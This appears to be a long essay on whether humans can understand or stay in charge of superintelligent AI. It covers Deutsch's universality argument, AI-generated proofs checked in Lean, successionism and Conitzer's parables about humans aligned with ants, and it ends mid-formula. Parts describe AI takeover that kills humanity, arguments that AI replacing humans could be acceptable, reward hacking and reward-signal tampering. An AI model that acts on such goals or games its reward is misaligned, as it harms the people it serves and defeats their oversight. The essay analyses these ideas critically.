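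An AI system with contract rights could also save its earnings, buy more computing power and leave the moderate category by becoming strong enough not to need its contracts. But AI systems might want courts to protect their property from one another, and might worry that seizing human property would weaken that protection. Still, a legal system can be reliable for its members and exclude everyone else. Humans have enforced one another's property rights for thousands of years without giving any to gerbils. Excluding people would be harder if they and the AI systems owned shares in the same companies, because a court could not easily cancel one group's shares without making the other group worry about its own.

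## The view that no unbridgeable gap exists

Contracts and trade protect people less as AI systems pull further ahead, but some writers deny that any system could get as far ahead of people as people are of gerbils. They accept that machines may be much faster and know much more, but they argue that gerbils lack a basic ability that people have, and that people don't lack anything comparable.

### Universal explainers

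The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general version of this argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He claims that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. A gerbil can learn that a rustling packet means food, but it can't wonder why the sun rises, guess at an answer and find a fault in its guess. People can, and Deutsch thinks this process has no limit. In his view, someone who doesn't understand quantum theory may lack time, knowledge or interest, but not the mental capacity to understand it.

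His argument relies on the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described a simple machine that could do any calculation a person could do by following rules, given the right program and enough time and storage. Modern computers are universal in the same sense, so an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can if it has enough storage and time. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could also work through any program step by step.

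Suppose a superintelligence had a thought that people couldn't follow. If people were only too slow or forgetful, Deutsch argues, they could use computers to help, as they already use paper, or eventually improve their brains. Any other obstacle would have to be one that no amount of computation could overcome. But the superintelligence is itself a computer, so Deutsch regards belief in such an obstacle as equivalent to belief in the supernatural.

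If he is right, the gerbil analogy is wrong about comprehension, because people have crossed a threshold that gerbils have not, and there is no second threshold for machines to cross. A machine could surpass people as a new laptop surpasses an old one, but not as a laptop surpasses a pocket calculator.

The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from running a program to understanding it. Someone could work through a chess program by hand for years and arrive at a brilliant move without knowing why it was good. So universal computation shows only that people could reproduce a superintelligence's thinking. The argument also requires human understanding to have no limits of its own. Deutsch points out that it already extends far beyond anything our ancestors needed to survive, such as to what happens inside stars. This is good evidence that human understanding is very general, but it can't show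 that our understanding is unlimited, because people couldn't give an example of an explanation that was beyond them.

### In principle and in a lifetime

The usual reply to Deutsch is that claims about what is possible "in principle" ignore time and memory. Suppose a supercomputer does 10^15 calculations a second and takes an hour to forecast tomorrow's weather. With enough storage, a computer that does a thousand calculations a second could produce the same forecast in about 114 million years. It would be odd to say that the slower computer can forecast the weather.

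People face similar limits. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through

250 × 60 × 8 × 365 ≈ 44 million words a year,

or about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is perhaps 11 trillion words, which would take the same reader 250,000 years. If a system noticed a pattern in details scattered across all that text, it could describe the pattern in a sentence, but nobody could retrace how it found it.

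Deutsch could answer that nobody needs to take in every detail of what a superintelligence knew. Astronomy students learn Newton's laws instead of reading every record of where the planets have been. An explanation is useful because it is much shorter than what it explains. The disagreement is then about whether everything a superintelligence knew would have an explanation short enough for people to learn.

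In mathematics, at least, some short statements have only very long proofs. No formula or program can use a statement's length to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, anybody could find out whether a statement had a proof by checking every possible proof up to that limit, and Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can do this. So even the shortest proofs of some theorems are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, but a much faster machine could presumably read some of them.

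Deutsch could still say that a billion-line proof with no simpler idea behind it isn't an explanation, so the machine wouldn't understand why the theorem was true either. This seems right, but it is little comfort to people who have to deal with a machine that knows things they can't check for themselves.

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram takes a position between these two in his 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* People make sense of the world by sorting it into a limited number of concepts, and a human language has only tens of thousands of common words for them. A larger brain might have many more concepts and notice regularities that people miss. Wolfram also asks whether some new ability, and so a second threshold, might appear in brains much larger than ours, as language seems to have appeared in human ones.

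Stephen Wolfram thinks that even a vast brain would be unable to predict much of what happens in the world. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it will end is to go through every step. A bigger brain might go through the steps faster, but it couldn't skip them. So a superintelligence might understand far more than people do and still have to wait, as they do, to see how such a process ends.

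### One scale or many

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the single scale of intelligence that the word "gap" suggests. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and expects AI systems to be different from people rather than above them.

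Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but one mind can still be better than another at everything. Suppose we score minds out of ten for memory, planning and language. We can't rank a mind that scores 9, 2, 5 against one that scores 4, 7, 5 without deciding which abilities matter most, but both are worse than one that scores 10 on all three. A mind also doesn't need to be better at everything to dominate. Squirrels are better than people at finding acorns, but people still decide where to build roads.

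Kelly also argues that no machine could be best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. He thought a mind that did many different things would do none of them very well. This prediction has held up poorly, since general-purpose AI models now write software and do research mathematics. But their abilities may still be very uneven. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. People would then keep some advantages, but the value of those advantages would depend on whether anyone with power needed the work that people still did better.

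Although Kelly and Deutsch both reject the gerbil analogy, they disagree about universality. Kelly objects that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. He argues that a mind running on silicon would therefore think very differently from one running on living tissue. This difference would make it harder for humans to understand, even if it were not superior. For example, few people consider octopuses superior to us, but it is still very hard to imagine what one is thinking.

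### What is wrong with the chimpanzee comparison

Vinding, who rejects the chimpanzee analogy, complains in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people use "intelligence" both for cognitive ability and for the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity.

Much of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees comes from tools and knowledge built up collectively. A person alone in a forest without them might not do much better than a chimpanzee, and would probably be worse at finding food. If so, an AI system with a better brain might not be far ahead of people who had the same tools. Vinding adds that most engines and power plants already achieve 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice more.

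He also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who thinks superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of companies. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, then use computers with those chips to design the next ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, and nothing like an intelligence explosion followed.

These are good reasons to expect an AI system to need time to become powerful, but weaker reasons to expect that it never will. An economy can build more solar panels even if it can't make each one much better, and humanity uses only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People also share their tools because they need one another, and a system that could run factories by itself would not have that reason to share.

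Vinding's argument is about power. The chimpanzee comparison has a separate flaw when applied to comprehension, because chimpanzees didn't build humans or teach them anything. Carlsmith's point that people, unlike chimpanzees, can shape their successors is usually about goals, but it applies to concepts too. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with human concepts and anyone can ask them questions in English, whereas a gerbil's owner can't even begin to explain the mortgage to it.

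But AI systems do not have to get their concepts from people. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave a program called AlphaZero only the rules of chess, and it became better than any human by playing against itself. Researchers can therefore use AlphaZero to test whether people can learn ideas that a machine discovered without them.

### Learning from superhuman players

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position it processes into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero selected from worse ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's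 games better than human games.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts, saw what AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the final round than in the first. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse by luck, the probability of all four improving would have been (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. There was also no comparison group, so the last puzzles may have been easier for them. And because the researchers picked concepts because they were teachable, the study can't show how much of what AlphaZero knows is beyond people.

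The evidence from the board game Go covers many more players. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality hardly changed for decades, then rose noticeably after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried before.

The players seem to have learned something general, such as when it is worth giving up territory for influence elsewhere on the board, rather than just memorising the computer's moves. According to the writer Henrik Karlsson, the researchers attributed only about 40 per cent of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised, and the rest to moves that differed from the program's.

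People can learn from a mind that is far better than they are, at least at Go, whereas gerbils learn nothing from watching their owners do accounts. But professional players still lose to Go programs, even though they understand some of the ideas that beat them.

### Proofs that people can check but not follow

Mathematics became a much harder test in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written largely by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

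Some experts could not follow the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the solution so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. But opinions of the writing differed. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile says the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

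A proof can be badly written without being beyond human understanding. Some evidence suggests that AI systems also argue differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge where the proofs were more complex. But people can understand an unfamiliar proof in elementary geometry, so this shows a difference in style rather than a limit on comprehension.

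About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small part of the language's software, checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects any that doesn't follow. Checking a proof this way requires no grasp of its overall idea, just as someone can check every sum in a company's accounts without learning why the company is losing money.

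In an extreme example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 300 words a page, the reader from the earlier calculation would finish in under two years, but a mathematician who needed an hour for each page would take about 86 years.

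Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any such proof.

1. Does the statement in the code mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Only the first needs human judgement, and for that people need to read the statement and its definitions but not the 17 million lines that follow. Torres recounts that by the next day, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics had confirmed that the code proved the library's existing version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo that also found no errors, including one with an independently written kernel.

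None of the four questions is about why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude worked out much of the argument, and Alpöge warned that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was right, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026). But mathematicians had hardly doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard said they had really wanted to know why it was true. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that proof and understanding "are now clearly two quite different things".

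Experts had been in a similar position with OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists spent about two weeks assessing OpenAI's proof that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they accepted the result after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, but did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

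Mathematicians can rationally rely on a result whose reasoning they don't follow, which the gerbil analogy doesn't account for. A gerbil can neither follow its owner's reasoning nor check the result. Deutsch's universality helps explain the difference. People could write down the rules of logic once and build a machine to check proofs against them, and those rules are the same however clever the author of the proof is.

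### Making the proofs shorter

The Riemann proof may also be much easier to understand than its length suggests. Alpöge admitted that the code was full of garbage he should have cleaned up. On 25 November, five days after he released it, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 220 times shorter. Rubinstein reports that the shorter version proves exactly the same statements and that six different kernels accepted it.

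Writing an account that people can read has been slower. Rubinstein used three AI systems to produce a 265-page guide, which covers only the original hypothesis, not the more general one that Alpöge also proved. The guide is still incomplete, since it reduces the proof to thirteen smaller claims but doesn't fully prove any of them.

One of OpenAI's October papers claimed to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would have upset the expected behaviour of the primes. Number theorists had been trying to do this for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that within about a month, Ben Green of Oxford had found a more elegant proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had a version only three pages long. So a result can look incomprehensible at first simply because its first proof was bad.

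In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that mathematicians should treat explaining a proof as a separate task from finding or checking it. He expects AI systems to get better at explaining too. But he warns that a very polished text can be easy to read and hard to learn from, because readers learn partly by struggling with the difficult steps.

Not every proof gets short enough for a person to check, though. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Others later cut this to 633 cases, but nobody has yet found a proof that a person could reasonably check by hand. Some results that AI systems discover may be like this.

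People are starting to rely on AI systems to explain proofs as well as write them. Bryce Kerr, who produced another of the simplified Landau–Siegel proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he rarely reads AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. This is much like asking a human author, and because he works out the details, he would probably notice a bad explanation. Someone who couldn't fill in the details would have to trust the model's explanation.

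Lean can't protect that person, because it checks the code and not the prose that comes with it. OpenAI published both in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team that included Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studied the written proof to learn why the checked result was true might therefore have been studying a different argument. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so a doctor who couldn't follow an AI's reasons for recommending a drug would need a clinical trial to find out whether it worked.

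## The view that replacing humans could be acceptable

Successionists think it would be acceptable or even good for worthier AI to replace humanity, whereas most people who worry about losing influence to superintelligence assume the loss would be bad. Successionists therefore care less about whether human preferences would keep shaping the future than about whether those preferences should.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards, is one of the best-known proponents of this view. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a web page that accompanies their book. Sutton imagines that AIs take over and kill everyone, then asks whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". He points out that humans succeeded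 many predecessors, and he calls it arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also argued that succession is inevitable, because no world government could prevent it and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power over time.

Neither argument shows that succession would be good. It isn't acceptable to kill someone's parents just because everyone's great-great-grandparents are dead and everyone alive will die eventually.

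The roboticist Hans Moravec made an earlier case in *Mind Children* (1988). He saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit its culture instead of its genes and eventually displace it. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did, so on this view people would lose less than they fear. Christiano has objected that comparing AI systems to the companies people create would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising its profits, and few people would feel proud of it.

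Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, is more selective about which AIs could acceptably replace humans. In the notes to the podcast episode *Scott Aaronson*, he describes his search for a "worthy successor" as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

*The Ideology of Successionism*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two versions of the view. Control successionists think AI systems should make the important decisions. Experiential successionists think a universe with AIs and no organic life could be better than one with people. Someone who wants an incorruptible AI to replace the prime minister is a mild control successionist, but might be horrified by the experiential version.

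### How common the view is

In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price calls people who hold this view "cheerful apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him as saying that their view is "a niche position in the AI world but includes influential believers". One of them is Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Elon Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

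Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes this kind of thinking as "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that he used to hold the view and that its supporters are a small but growing group. Neither estimate comes from a survey. Faggella seems to think his supporters are rare. At a symposium he organised in New York, he told a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with the speaker.

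The estimates also depend on who is counted. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects that the term covers only people who want newly created AIs to displace humans. Others want to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts many of them as supporters of human extinction too, because biological humans would probably disappear either way.

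Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has often talked about humans merging with AI. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system.) But merging might not keep people in charge for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines playing alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that the human now adds nothing to such a team, and expects the same to happen to people who merge with AI.

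Musk used Altman's metaphor in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk may not have meant that, since a bootloader normally stays on the computer after startup.

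Some people accept the loss of human control without approving of it. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a man who builds AI at a large company says permanent rule by a benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but is much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, found this attitude common there. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, so people will be drawn to ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain the view's appeal, but it does not show that the view is false.

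### From moral status to a good future

Arguments for successionism often run three claims together.

1. AI systems could be moral patients, which means that their welfare or preferences would matter for their own sake.
2. A future run by AI systems could be as good as one run by humans.
3. Humans therefore have no special claim to steer the future.

One can accept that AI systems might be moral patients without being a successionist. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed the gerbil-in-a-box thought experiment, attacks what he calls "meat chauvinism". But in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he also suggests that humans may be special because nobody can copy, predict or rewind a human mind the way they can a computer program.

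In the comments on Aaronson's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that people recognise one another as persons by how they behave, whatever the physics behind it. Aaronson replied that he would change his speculations if evidence undermined them. Kosoy asked what could count as evidence, and described a scientist who secretly resets the quantum state of a baby's brain to one he has on file, which makes the baby, Alice, copyable in principle. Alice grows up, becomes a computer scientist, marries Bob and has three children. If Bob found the scientist's records, it would be absurd for him to stop regarding her as a person. The example is a good reason to doubt that being copyable stops a mind from mattering.

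However, a being can matter morally without being fit to run the world. A toddler's pain matters, and so does a dictator's. To show that AI systems would run things well, successionists need to say something about what those systems would do.

Utilitarians have perhaps the simplest reason to think an AI civilisation could be as good as a human one. They want as much happiness, or as many satisfied preferences, as possible, regardless of whose they are. If unaligned AI systems took over and got what they wanted, many preferences would be satisfied. Alignment would then matter a great deal to people alive today, but from an impartial point of view it might make little difference.

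This argument requires the AI systems to be conscious, at least for utilitarians who care about happiness. Conscious AI is plausible because consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was something like a flatworm. A conscious AI might also enjoy achieving a silly goal, such as getting a paperclip, as much as a person enjoys getting a luxury watch they had longed for. Humans also fall short of utilitarian standards, since they raise billions of animals in miserable conditions for food.

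But an AI civilisation might have its own equivalent of factory farms, if fear or stress made its workers more productive. It might also produce very little happiness compared with a civilisation that set out to create good lives. A simple model shows why someone who cares about creating good lives might prefer humans to stay in charge. Suppose there are N possible values, of which humans hold k, including yours, and give each equal weight. Your value gets a weight of 1/k. An unaligned AI that picks k values at random has a k/N chance of including yours, so the weight it can be expected to give your value is

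(k / N) × (1 / k) = 1 / N.

If N is a million and k is a thousand, humans give your value a thousand times as much weight as the AI does. But AI systems that learn from human writing don't acquire their values at random. If an AI had a 50 per cent chance of acquiring any given human value, the expected weight would be 1/(2k), and human control would be only twice as good. So whether an unaligned AI's future would be nearly as good as a human one depends heavily on how training affects the AI's values, which can't be determined from utilitarianism.

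There is also a case for waiting. If humans stay in charge and later decide that AI systems would do better, they can still hand over control, but they probably couldn't take it back afterward. A successionist might answer that humans would waste the opportunity by using all the resources for themselves. That is possible, but it would have to be very likely to justify an irreversible choice on so little evidence.

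### An unaligned successor

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with successionists on several points. They care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like human ones. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they describe a future locked into 21st-century human values as dystopian. They disagree with successionists mainly about what would happen if companies built superintelligence soon.

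They doubt that such a system would necessarily be conscious. Even if it were, they wouldn't expect it to want a universe full of flourishing minds, because most possible minds don't value minds unlike their own. Handing it control could therefore destroy the variety that successionists hope for, including any alien civilisations in its way. But training doesn't pick minds at random, so the claim about most possible minds is weak evidence of what a trained system would value.

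Soares illustrates the worry with a parable about engineers who assume that an AI's values will be complex and therefore worthwhile. Their AI kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets ever speak the same lines, but nobody is watching, and the AI has no feelings about the shows.

*The Ideology of Successionism* similarly argues that attempts to define value scientifically can give implausible results. If complexity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce something, random noise scores higher than any poem. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is highest in a dispersed cloud of gas, and its opposite is highest when everything is at absolute zero and nothing moves. The essay suggests that "potentia", Faggella's own word for what matters, probably avoids such results only by being vague.

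A reader replied that potentia isn't a quantity to maximise and that successors could respect human individuality. Another pointed out that people might come to prefer a particular AI to any children they might have, because it was compassionate and poetic. The objection about formulas doesn't apply to that kind of successionism, because somebody who admires an AI for its compassion is judging it much as people judge one another.

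### Whether people may prefer themselves

Even if an AI civilisation would be wonderful, people might reasonably object to its replacing them. *The Ideology of Successionism* compares successionists to someone who proposes replacing a forest with plastic plants that are greener and have more of whatever else people like about forests. A person who loves the forest can refuse without first listing everything good about it. The essay argues that people are likewise "allowed to have goals" just because they have them, and don't have to prove that their survival is optimal.

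One commenter objected that if everyone is allowed to pursue their own goals without justifying them, then AI companies are allowed to keep building AI, and the AI is allowed to take the universe. Another said he felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since he expected neither to share his values.

The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to values that produced nothing she considered good. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the economist Robin Hanson responds that human values have already changed a great deal and would keep changing without AI. That is true, but future humans will probably still have bodies, childhoods and friends, so their values seem more likely to overlap with Grace's than the values of a new kind of mind.

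People can have a strong claim to go on living and run their own affairs without having a claim to decide what happens in every galaxy forever. Similarly, a woman may refuse to give up a kidney even to someone who would do more good with it, but this doesn't entitle her to control everyone else's kidneys.

If AI systems could leave the Earth alone by giving up less than a billionth of their resources, they would gain almost nothing by killing everyone. That makes extinction hard to defend even for someone who thinks AI systems should inherit the universe. Torres doubts that superior beings would keep useless humans around, but this prediction about their behavior gives no reason to think that getting rid of humans would be right.

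### What humans owed the gerbils

The argument for this view compares humans to gerbils. Few people think the world should have stayed arranged for gerbils, with plenty of seeds and dry soil, fewer owls, and no hospitals or violins. A gerbil's inability to see the point of a violin isn't evidence that violins are worthless, and humans might similarly fail to see the value of what a superintelligence did. On this view, having preferences and arriving first doesn't give a species the right to decide everything forever.

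Being glad that humans, rather than gerbils, shaped the world doesn't imply that gerbils' preferences count for nothing, or that humans would have been justified in wiping them out. Gerbils still exist, so they are an example of a species that never got to shape the world, not of one that was replaced. Nor does it imply that the change was good because humans are cleverer. People are glad of it because of things like medicine, music and friendship. If an equally clever species had covered the continents to count grains of sand, there would be little reason to prefer its world to the gerbils'.

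Humans are also judging the gerbil case as the species that won. Unlike gerbils, which never had a chance to object, humans can ask what AI systems would do before building them.

### Developing human values without discarding them

Aaronson takes an intermediate position, which Faggella sums up in the episode's title as AGI that "evolves our values without replacing them". Faggella told Aaronson that a future AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to humans as human values are to a sea snail, and that people should make peace with this. Aaronson replied that some moral principles, such as the Golden Rule, might be universal, in that every thriving civilisation would accept them just as it would accept that 5 is prime.

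He presents this only as a possibility. He adds that humans are the only animals known to understand complex numbers, yet complex numbers may still be a fundamental part of reality. Morality could likewise be more than a human invention, even if only humans have worked much of it out. Faggella hopes this is right but suspects the Golden Rule is mostly a mammalian habit.

Even if every superintelligence accepted the Golden Rule, humans would be safe only if these systems applied it to humans. Many gerbil owners accept the rule but still keep gerbils in tanks.

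Aaronson says that if the values of future AI systems turned out to be utterly alien, he would find it hard to have any preferences about their world and would just want to enjoy life while he could. But people could object to some of the consequences without understanding the morality behind them. For example, someone whose grandchildren were starving could object without understanding why an AI had allowed it.

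Other writers also want something between permanent human rule and replacement. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, Carlsmith describes a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, in which AI is a set of tools that help people think more clearly. Forethought has published an argument for giving AI systems a larger role. Its author worries that AIs could lock in the moral beliefs of the 21st century, and would rather hand over to systems that philosophise carefully and act on their conclusions, even when those depart far from current practice. This resembles extrapolating people's preferences, but the systems could reach conclusions that few people would recognise as an improvement. If one of them concluded that keeping pets was as wrong as slavery, some people would call it moral progress and others value drift, and checking what most people already believed wouldn't settle the argument.

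## Whether a weaker mind's preferences can guide a stronger one

Even if developers solve alignment and a superintelligence tries to do what people want, it would soon face choices that nobody had ever imagined. People might have no preferences about those choices for it to follow. Human values could then remain part of the system's goals but determine very little of what it does.

The problem is hard to illustrate, because people can't give an example of an option that people couldn't think of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, therefore swaps the roles and imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with themselves. He assumes that the alignment works and that nobody enhances the ants' brains. The humans have to go by the ants' own concepts, so taking good care of the ants isn't enough. Seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans illustrate different approaches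 to aligning AI.

### Seven ways to serve ants

In the first memoir, the humans have a few tasks that ants can understand, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. They never develop themselves further. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans have no theory of infectious disease and aren't sure the deaths call for a response. They go on helping the ants that remain.

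The humans in the second memoir can act as they like, but their reward is the satisfaction of killing an anteater near the colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the ants and spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before they are killed. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. People could have foreseen the problem in the usual examples, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, but the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

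Training an AI system to copy approved behaviour might prevent this. In the third memoir, the humans can study whatever they like in their spare time, but what they do for the ants hardly changes. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies but do nothing about it, and with fewer bridges to build, they have more time to study.

The fourth memoir represents AI that only answers questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed. The humans tell the ants where food and predators are, but some ants still get eaten because knowing where a predator is doesn't always help. The humans can't explain infection to the ants, so the ants are helpless against the fungus.

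In the fifth memoir, the humans may act on what they have learned, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They can turn an infected ant away from the nest but can't make an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that this rule might not prevent reward hacking, since the humans could steer ants towards an anteater and then kill the anteater at the last moment.

In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ants' nests and surroundings as sacred and everything else as open to change. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, and plan to move the Earth as the Sun evolves. The ants don't know what a planet is. They might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different nests, but they can't leave the Earth because moving them or altering a nest would violate what the humans hold sacred.

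In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. This resembles the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should be uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from behaviour. The Council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaning, because to understand such options "the ants would have to be different from what they are". If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own opinion about what is good for ants.

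In several of these stories, the ants die because the humans' methods are limited, not because anyone is unsure what ants want. A colony presumably wants to survive, and an antifungal would help it do so. Similarly, a vet can trim a gerbil's teeth so that it can eat, even though the gerbil doesn't understand the method. The ants would still have good reason to limit the humans' methods, since letting humans with a slightly wrong aim use any method leads to anteater farms, and ants can't check the aim. The space-travelling humans and the Council have a harder problem. They can use almost any method, but they still don't know what the ants would want them to do.

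Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a smaller gap in mind. If AI understood each subject only slightly better than a talented person could after a lifetime of study, people could still contribute usefully to decisions. He doubts that AI would stop there, partly because humans appeared so recently, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. Deutsch, who thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, would say the explanations so far have been inadequate. Conitzer finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly better than people at some things, such as engineering, and worse at others. Such a system might design an organism that killed everyone, but people would easily understand why they didn't want that.

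He also considers a system that knows far more than people about everything except what it is like to be human. People would then have information the system needed to serve them.

### When the concepts change

The Council's difficulty is an extreme case of a problem that can arise whenever an agent learns something important. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Somebody then replaces its physics with quantum theory, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent's goal now refers to something missing from its picture of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan anything.

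Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, could avoid the crisis because those inputs stay the same whatever theory the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what happens in the world, and the agent might tamper with the signal instead of bringing about what they want.

He proposes translating the goal. Suppose U(y) is the value the agent placed on each state y in its old picture of the world. The value of a state x in the new picture is then

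V(x) = Σ φ(y | x) × U(y),

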